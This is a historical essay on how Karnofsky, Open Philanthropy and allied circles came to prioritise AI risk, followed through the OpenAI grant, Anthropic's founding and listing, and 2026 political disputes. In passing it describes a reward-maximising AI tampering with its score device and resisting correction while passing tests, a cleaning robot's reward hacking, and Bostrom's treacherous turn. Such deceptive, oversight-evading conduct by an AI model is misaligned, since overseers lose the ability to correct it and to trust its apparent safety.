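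Bentham is famous partly because later generations agreed with him, so anyone who studies famous thinkers will find more good predictions than bad ones. Karnofsky knew this and looked for serious mistakes that famous scientists had made outside their own subjects. He found fewer than he expected. But his test still covered only people whose other ideas had worked, and left out forgotten writers who had reasoned just as boldly and been wrong. He admitted that his reasons were "far from conclusive" and did not think it unreasonable for a reader to keep his old opinion.

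### How much his friends mattered

The dates partly support Karnofsky's view that his changing social circle was only a minor factor in his change of mind about AI. He suspected by June 2014 that people were wrongly neglecting AI, and he accepted the alignment problem as a real risk by early 2015. The first firm evidence that he shared a house with Dario Amodei is from early 2016, so the household probably did not start the change.

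Karnofsky's friends influenced him more than his housemates did. The first influence he named was what friends and acquaintances in AI told him about their colleagues, and he also relied on friends to learn how researchers had received *Superintelligence*. During 2015 he changed his mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive, after long discussions with his advisers Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He wrote in May 2016 that without this new view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. He may have considered these conversations research rather than part of his social life, which would explain why he rated the social factor so low.

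Amodei and Steinhardt had disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2013 about how to make AI safe, and they wanted researchers to study the danger in ordinary machine-learning systems. These friends had not simply passed on MIRI's opinions, so Karnofsky's friendships may explain which safety research he funded better than why he took the danger seriously.

### The case for making AI a priority

Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in March 2015 and published a report on its risks that August. In May 2016, Karnofsky made the full case for this priority in two essays. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much good extra work could do).

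His argument for importance began with "transformative AI", by which he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would qualify, for example, if it did all the work of human scientists in developing some revolutionary technology, if it did most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of employing people, or if it became the basis of weapons or surveillance powerful enough to transform society. It would not have to be conscious or better than people at everything, so the term covered more possibilities than Bostrom's "superintelligence".

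Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a perfect investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a figure of at least 1 per cent. His estimate was consistent with Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, in which half of those who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. But Karnofsky gave surveys little weight, because people seemed to answer them without much thought, and researchers who were unusually excited about AI might be more likely to respond.

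Karnofsky relied more on his advisers' attempt to list the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three other young researchers worked on the list. It did not look very long, and several problems seemed likely to share a solution. Deep learning had already succeeded in areas as different as image recognition and Go. The best programs' error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below the 5.1 per cent of a trained human, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

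He tested the figure by comparing it with other predictions. He gave no more than a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, because he could name difficult steps that would take a long time, but he could name no such step for AI. This is a sensible way to avoid picking a number at random, but a lack of known obstacles may only mean that nobody has reached them yet. Karnofsky acknowledged that he could not expect the estimate to convince outsiders, because it depended on private conversations with people whose judgement he had learned to trust.

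Transformative AI could cause a catastrophe by accident or through misuse. In the second essay, now on Coefficient Giving's website, Karnofsky wrote that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. He was much less alarmed than Yudkowsky, but he thought even a modest chance of such a disaster made AI more important than any of the American policy issues Open Philanthropy had studied.

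After *Superintelligence* and Musk's donation, Karnofsky worried for a time that the events that had convinced him might have convinced everyone else too, and that the field was no longer neglected enough to need his help. Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the Future of Life Institute's grants competition, to survey the field. The field was still very small. In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.

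His greatest doubt had always been about tractability, because he had thought transformative AI would be so unlike existing systems that early safety work would be useless. This objection mattered less if there was a real chance of such AI within twenty years, and he had also heard about problems that researchers could start on at once. One concerned programs like DeepMind's Atari player, which learn to raise a score. A much more capable system with access to the real world could make the device that reports its score always show the maximum, and then stop anyone from changing it back. Such a system might seem safe in every test, because it would tamper with the device only once it had learned enough to succeed.

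In 2016 Karnofsky mainly committed his own and his colleagues' time, because he saw few projects ready for large grants. He also feared premature regulation, which made him wary of paying people to talk about the dangers of AI, since they might exaggerate them to attract attention. Dewey, who by 2017 ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, confirmed in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) that the work was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

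### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-known statement of these problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from Open Philanthropy's advisers. It discussed "accidents", meaning unintended harm caused by a badly designed system, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

Such a robot could go wrong in five ways. It might knock over a vase because going round the vase would take longer, which is a harmful side effect of pursuing its goal. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover its camera, which researchers call reward hacking. Its owner could not check every decision, so it would have to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback. While experimenting with faster ways to mop, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

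A programmer could penalize a program for breaking the vase. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which called the 2016 paper a landmark, explained that complicated surroundings contain too many kinds of "vases" to list, so researchers looked for more general methods. Some built AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one, a program has to reach a place without causing a change it cannot undo. Others worked on "inverse reward design", in which a program treats its stated goal as incomplete. This helped it avoid some side effects its designers had not mentioned.

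Yudkowsky had asked people to worry about a machine that did not exist and that they might have only one chance to get right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and his colleagues, described faults that a graduate student could reproduce in a simulation, try to fix and write a paper about. Researchers could work on these faults without expecting an intelligence explosion or having any opinion about the value of future generations. The list of problems remained useful, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the paper's example of a cleaning robot to explain them.

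"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the subject respectable but left out much of what had frightened people in Berkeley. None of its five problems was Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. Researchers could make good progress on cleaning robots and still have no way to detect such deception. Amodei and his colleagues expected work on simple systems to help make powerful ones safer, whereas Yudkowsky thought powerful systems would fail in new ways.

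### The first grants

Good Ventures, which supplied the money, and Open Philanthropy published the dates and amounts of the main grants.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for its grants competition | $1,186,000 | Up to three years |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year |
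| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |

Open Philanthropy's first grant added to Musk's money, paying for good proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Musk had limited the competition to $6 million, in equal parts over three years, so the Future of Life Institute could not spend the full amount if it chose any shorter projects. Amodei joined the panel that judged the proposals. He recommended eleven for the second round. Ten went through, and four won grants.

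Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed the results in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) and thought those four would probably have failed without him. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed, and six of the eight had gone fairly well. But the staff were more worried than before that researchers might describe their usual work as safety research to get a grant. Dewey supplied many of the judgements in this review and had helped run the competition, so he was partly assessing his own work.

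Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI was meant to make safety a normal academic subject and give students a place to learn about it. Russell did not plan to announce the centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy recorded a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Few funders publish predictions that could embarrass them, though the judgement of the centre's reputation relied on people Open Philanthropy already trusted.

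Open Philanthropy examined MIRI much more closely. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed its recent work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research plans. Most of the work concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi can reasonably give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. MIRI wanted general rules for such judgements because an AI would often have to act before it could finish its calculations.

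Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found most of this work difficult but unimpressive. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years, unsupervised. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years. One paper was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not its research was good. The prediction may have been right, but it also meant that a bad review could hardly count against MIRI.

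Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year that would have paid for four to six more researchers. It wanted to recognise MIRI for describing the alignment problem in detail when few others cared about it, and to support a way of thinking that other researchers might be missing. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most hopeful about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's staff also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some AI researchers off the subject. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

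A year later Open Philanthropy raised the amount to $1.25 million a year. An outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name, had written a very positive review of MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Most of the advisers' arguments still left the staff sceptical of MIRI's research, but the staff now thought it much clearer that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made several other grants by then, so they worried less that a large sum would look like a full endorsement.

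### A seat on OpenAI's board

The OpenAI grant was more than four times as large as the three earlier grants in the table combined. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and more study of future policy problems. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy received no shares.

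OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from Karnofsky's role rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization" with far more influence than any group that worked only on safety, so someone who cared about safety should be present when OpenAI made decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on giving everyone access to AI, but they believed its leaders had since become more cautious.

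Open Philanthropy's staff named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined first-rate researchers with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. They based this largely on the opinions of their technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI and were Karnofsky's housemates. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant page, along with Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, but described no steps to keep them from affecting the decision. It had been more careful with MIRI's $500,000 grant, when it hired outside reviewers and chose papers for review partly to avoid work that Christiano might have helped with. For OpenAI's $30 million grant, it described talks with other AI companies and safety organisations, but no comparable outside review.

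### Ben Hoffman's criticism and the replies

Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a blog post also published on LessWrong, that the grant would increase the danger. If OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, he wrote, DeepMind had a close rival and so a reason to hurry. Like Scott Alexander, he thought OpenAI's openness would help less careful groups. He thought it more likely that the research was not leading to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from people working on the real problem.

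Several commenters replied that he had misunderstood the field. They said the race had never been between only two companies, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had strong research groups. Andrew Schreiber thought AlphaGo's victories had done far more than OpenAI to make governments in Asia compete. Jeffrey Ladish argued that AI researchers would listen to safety advice from people who produced impressive AI themselves, which MIRI did not.

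Christiano wrote that one more company did make cooperation harder, other things being equal, but that a sufficiently well-intentioned one might improve matters. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position if he believed Google was likely to act destructively. Christiano was defending his employer, but he conceded that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment, and the benefit of the grant depended on Karnofsky's ability to change that. Hoffman's argument was mostly about whether OpenAI should exist. Since OpenAI already existed, the grant was harmful only if the extra money and approval did more damage than Karnofsky could prevent from the board.

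Sarah Constantin, another commenter, wrote that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism", since Open Philanthropy's largest grant had gone to the employer of two of Karnofsky's old friends and housemates. She later explained that she saw nothing wrong with finding opportunities through friends, as long as someone judged them by impersonal standards. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Amodei, replied that grants were not prizes in a fair contest and that most of the other leading AI groups could not accept donations. Hoffman cared less about the friendships, pointing out that the MIRI grant had involved similar conflicts. He worried more about a strategy of giving money to whoever already had the most in order to influence them.

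Constantin also feared that the grant would change what people meant by AI safety. She thought that if the field became best known through a company that did ordinary machine learning, young researchers would conclude that they could work on safety without giving up a normal career. In her view, the hardest part of the problem would need entirely new mathematics. Christiano answered that researchers should try the easier approaches thoroughly before asking everyone to attempt something so difficult. He thought his own approach had about a 50% chance of working, and said MIRI thought it obviously could not work.

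*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that OpenAI must be getting something besides money in return for the seat, because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. Hoffman concluded that it was getting Open Philanthropy's public approval, which future donors would read as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety. A commenter objected that a pledge was not money in the bank. Later figures supported the objection. By OpenAI's account, its donors gave roughly $135 million, of which $30 million would be more than a fifth. Hoffman had already answered that if the money did matter to OpenAI, the grant would speed up the research he was worried about.

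Open Philanthropy promised to ask each year whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Constantin had warned that outsiders would find this almost impossible to judge, because directors exert their influence in private. A commenter in a later EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, agreed that it is very hard to establish what a board would have done without one of its members.

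## 2017 to 2026: from shared houses to AI companies, and rival explanations of the early years

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 so that somebody who cared about safety would be present when it made decisions. Less than four years later, several of his friends left OpenAI to start their own AI company, Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. By then, scholars, journalists and politicians were arguing about how this circle had come to fear AI.

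### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a program a goal that nobody can write down exactly. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the first program's reward. In one test, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way.

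OpenAI later used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn its language models into ChatGPT. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao points out that this method and several other ideas behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including automatic code writing and scaling laws, formulas for how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Many of the people most worried about AI felt that OpenAI had turned their work against its purpose. Ben Hoffman had warned in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI might speed up dangerous research. The history of these projects partly supports him, although other companies might have found the same methods a little later.

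The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI under Sam Altman was putting products ahead of safety research. Hao adds that Dario Amodei had stopped trusting Altman, who he thought had not been open about a deal with Microsoft. The group announced Anthropic in 2021. Its founders included Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, who had both known Dario Amodei for years. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the same year.

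Some of Anthropic's first money came from the old network too. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, according to *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile history of the company on the Chinese business website Huxiu (虎嗅网). The round was about seventy times what the AI safety field had spent in 2014. Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind, so he had now backed two companies developing the technology he feared. Dustin Moskovitz invested as well, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, put in $500 million. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic raised $884 million for the exchange's customers.

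Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, reporting to Kaplan, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. He was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their engagement when it made the OpenAI grant in 2017, but Anthropic did not announce that it had hired him. A spokesperson confirmed the hire when Mathews and Goldman asked.

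Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, beating the record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News valued the company at $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), while Tangermann put it at just over $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). Both figures can be right, because the share price fell from $111 to about $97 within minutes. Bostrom's term also appeared in the prospectus, where the list of risks for shareholders began with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026).

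### How close Anthropic is to effective altruism

Anthropic's founders have tried to separate the company from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology" (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile.

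Anthropic's founders have documented ties to effective altruism, whatever they call themselves. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to take the Giving What We Can pledge, and he must have signed within a year of its launch, because 64 people had joined by then. He was already supporting GiveWell, and he later advised Open Philanthropy. In early 2025 the members of a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites a Time report that also found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

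The founders had good commercial reasons to avoid the effective altruist label, which makes their denials weaker evidence. Many people in technology dropped it after FTX collapsed. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned after five days, and many in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism because one director had worked at Open Philanthropy and another had also been active in the movement. But the board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and one of the directors who voted to remove him, Adam D'Angelo, was not known as an effective altruist.

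The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, goes to the other extreme. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. The movement may well get some of that money, since the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But Anthropic also sells software to businesses and has taken billions from Amazon and Google, and some effective altruists think that nobody should be building what it builds. It seems fair to say that people from the movement helped found, fund and govern Anthropic, but that the movement does not control it.

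### Did the arguments persuade them?

The simplest explanation for the community's focus on AI risk, and the one most participants give, is that they heard good arguments, saw AI improve and changed their minds. Evidence for this would include objections that people stated in public and later dropped for a reason, and similar changes of mind among people who lived far from Berkeley.

Karnofsky published his objections in 2012, and in 2016 he explained why he had dropped several of them. He had held out for about seven years among people he liked who disagreed with him, which is hard to explain if he only wanted to fit in. Stuart Russell reached a similar view as a professor with his own reputation to protect. Effective altruists outside the Bay Area also became more concerned about AI between 2015 and 2017.

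This explanation works less well for people who changed their minds quickly. The sceptics whom Anna Salamon remembered being persuaded during the 2013 summit may have heard the arguments properly for the first time, but no new evidence about AI appeared that week. Some LessWrong readers probably also trusted Yudkowsky himself, as the 2014 survey suggested.

Timing is also a problem, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published nearly all the main arguments by 2009, but far more people accepted them after 2014. Progress in AI explains part of the delay, and so does the prestige that *Superintelligence* gave to the same ideas.

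Memoirs are also imperfect evidence, because people remember the reasons they gave for a decision better than they remember who was with them when they made it. Karnofsky may have underestimated his friends' influence for this reason.

### Was poverty relief a public face?

Gleiberman thinks the concern about existential risk was there from the beginning and that the work on poverty served to recruit people. If that is right, the early documents should show leaders discussing existential risk with one another while talking to everyone else about poverty.

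To a large extent they do. Toby Ord and William MacAskill discussed existential risk when they first met in 2009, but in 2013 MacAskill was writing about poverty for a general audience. Newcomers and insiders were reading different things. Gleiberman deserves credit for collecting the evidence.

A stronger version of her claim, that the leaders concealed their real aim, does not fit the documents. Her examples were all public, and so was Peter Singer's 2013 article on preventing extinction. GiveWell is even stronger evidence against the claim, because it told donors not to support the Singularity Institute, which a front for the institute would be unlikely to do. MacAskill's first reaction to Ord also shows that not all the Oxford founders were convinced at the start.

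The money is also evidence against concealment. People who gave to malaria nets because GiveWell recommended them paid for malaria nets.

Jeff Sebo (2024), writing in a Georgetown law journal, states the charge more exactly. Philosophers call a moral theory "esoteric" if it does the most good when people do not think or talk in its terms. Sebo hypothesizes that effective altruism is partly esoteric. He argues that to do the most good, people have to use that ultimate aim to select other, more immediate aims. He notes that whether the movement is esoteric is an empirical question, which he cannot fully answer.

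By this reasoning, a group could conclude that malaria nets are the best introduction to its ideas, and mention extinction later. Singer gave similar advice at the 2013 summit, where he told attendees to present their ideas in ways that newcomers could accept. A group can do this without anyone lying, but someone who joined to fight malaria and then went to the 2015 conference at Google, as Dylan Matthews did, could still reasonably feel misled.

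### Did it come from transhumanism?

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, look further back. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share founders, members and a vision of a perfected humanity, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics.

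Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, more bluntly describes longtermism as libertarian transhumanism combined with the settlement of space and grounded in utilitarian ethics. Torres knows the tradition from the inside, having read Ray Kurzweil in about 2006, come to believe that superintelligence was inevitable, and later worked as one of Kurzweil's research assistants. Torres also quotes the New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, in which a friend remembers him talking excitedly about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* at Princeton in 2007.

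If the concern has this ancestry, transhumanists and their hopes should appear in the early documents, and they appear throughout the Singularity Institute's. The institute's first declared aim was to create a self-improving AI, and Kurzweil helped set up its Summit. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many minds could run on computers around distant stars. Even Ord has a connection through *The Reversal Test*, his 2006 paper with Bostrom, which argued that many objections to raising human intelligence come from a bias towards the status quo.

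The early documents of GiveWell and Giving What We Can do not fit this explanation, because they dealt with poverty. People with no interest in living for ever could also accept the argument about AI, because a catastrophe would kill everyone already alive.

The theory has more trouble explaining why hope turned into fear. Transhumanists mostly wanted superintelligence to arrive soon, as Yudkowsky once had, and Kurzweil's many readers never formed a worried community. So transhumanism explains why these people took superintelligence seriously when almost nobody else did, but they needed another reason to fear it.

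Eugenics is the most contested part of the argument. Wanting to let people improve their own minds is different from having a state decide who may have children, though critics answer that both rank people by intelligence. An idea's origin cannot settle whether it is true; chemistry, for example, grew partly out of alchemy.

### Did money and proximity create the concern?

In another 2024 First Monday paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety as sociologists might study any new science. They described a community that sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, each of which supports the others. For instance, a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon makes a career in safety look urgent, and people who change careers then write research that later forecasters read. Members also take their assumptions with them when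 they move into companies, universities and government.

Hao puts more emphasis on billionaires, whose money she argues turned effective altruism from a niche philosophy into a mainstream movement. She says it found its most loyal audience in San Francisco, where people largely worked, lived and dated within the movement. She cites estimates that funding for the movement's AI safety research rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. She thinks the money added to alarm at the rapid improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, and that this alarm also brought in more money.

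The money arrived too late to have created the original concern. The Singularity Institute paid modest salaries in 2011, and programmers could earn much more at nearby companies. But funding did affect which small organisations survived, and without Peter Thiel's donations the institute might not have lasted until its arguments became popular.

After 2014, the documents fit the theory much better. Elon Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's grants paid for jobs, papers and students where there had been hardly any, and some applicants may have relabelled their usual work as safety research to get the money.

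The effect of living close together is visible earlier but harder to measure. In 2017, effective altruists in the Bay Area gave AI a higher priority than those elsewhere did, but people already worried about AI had good reasons to move there, and nobody recorded what the Bay Area group had believed before arriving.

Rao agrees that the resulting network is powerful, but he blames a habit of mind more than money or shared houses. His term "EA formation" covers everything from rationalist blogs to parts of the AI industry, including anyone its methods have shaped, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. In his view, its members combine very abstract moral reasoning with an unusually strong urge to act on their conclusions. He thinks that when two values cannot be compared on one scale, they assume better analysis would solve the problem when they should accept that their method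 has limits.

The early documents contain many examples of what he describes. Bostrom multiplied numbers of stars by centuries to estimate how many people could live in the future, and some readers then changed their careers. But Karnofsky's 2011 essay against taking such estimates literally came from the same community, and GiveWell built its reputation on site visits and field evidence. A style of reasoning also doesn't explain why the community chose AI. LessWrong's readers had learned that style more thoroughly than anyone, yet more of them named an engineered pandemic than AI as the most likely catastrophe.

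### The history in the politics of autumn 2026

Until 2026, few people outside universities and the technology industry cared which explanation was right. That September, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Musk called for slower development. President Trump replied that the danger was a hoax. Scribner reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks accused groups linked to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

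A week later Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. It names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also mentions his sister, and her husband's former role at a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot".

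The ties are real, and Open Philanthropy itself published several of them in 2017, but the memo's history is less reliable. Amodei was an early donor and adviser, but philosophers in Oxford and two former hedge-fund employees in New York started the organisations that became effective altruism. The movement also did not build the "pipeline". Effective altruists enlarged a field that others had begun, as Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute nine years before Giving What We Can was founded. Two of that field's most important early donors, Thiel and Musk, later became prominent supporters of Trump.

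Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explained why the movement makes a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, about 70 per cent of its members leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Opponents of regulation can therefore present fear of AI as the opinion of a small, odd elite. That was a fair description of the people who feared AI in 2012, but the fear is now more common. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

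Singer (2026) replied in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, pointing to donors who had directed $1.4 billion through evaluators such as GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,100 a life. This is a good answer to the charge that the movement cares more about shrimp than people, but it does not address the complaint about AI. Gleiberman might notice that a defender of the movement had once again put poverty first.

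Some of the administration's critics on the left also criticized the movement. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, considered its excesses far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth. In his early article on earning to give, MacAskill did offer a moral reason to become a banker, but he also asked the banker to give much of the money away. And Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had already decided to give away most of their fortune when they met GiveWell.

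Scharpf, an economist who founded a health organisation, pointed out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) that the movement did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. When Ord compared treatments in 2009, for example, he used a unit that health economists had developed decades earlier. Torres hopes to bring the TESCREAL theory to the progressives elected to Congress in November, and is founding an institute to do so.

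The Chinese site Huxiu has also published a version of this history. Its article traces Anthropic from GiveWell's blog through the San Francisco group house, then likens the network's alliance with wealthy investors to the one between German racial mystics and Heinrich Himmler. The article gets much of the chronology right, including Amodei's early donations through GiveWell, but nothing in that chronology supports the comparison.

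Other critics worry more about the present effects of the old friendships. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams 2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sarah Constantin raised a smaller version of this worry in 2017, when she said the OpenAI grant looked like nepotism. Open Philanthropy had no shares in OpenAI then, whereas after Anthropic's listing, some of the people likely to fund research on whether Anthropic is safe owned part of the company.
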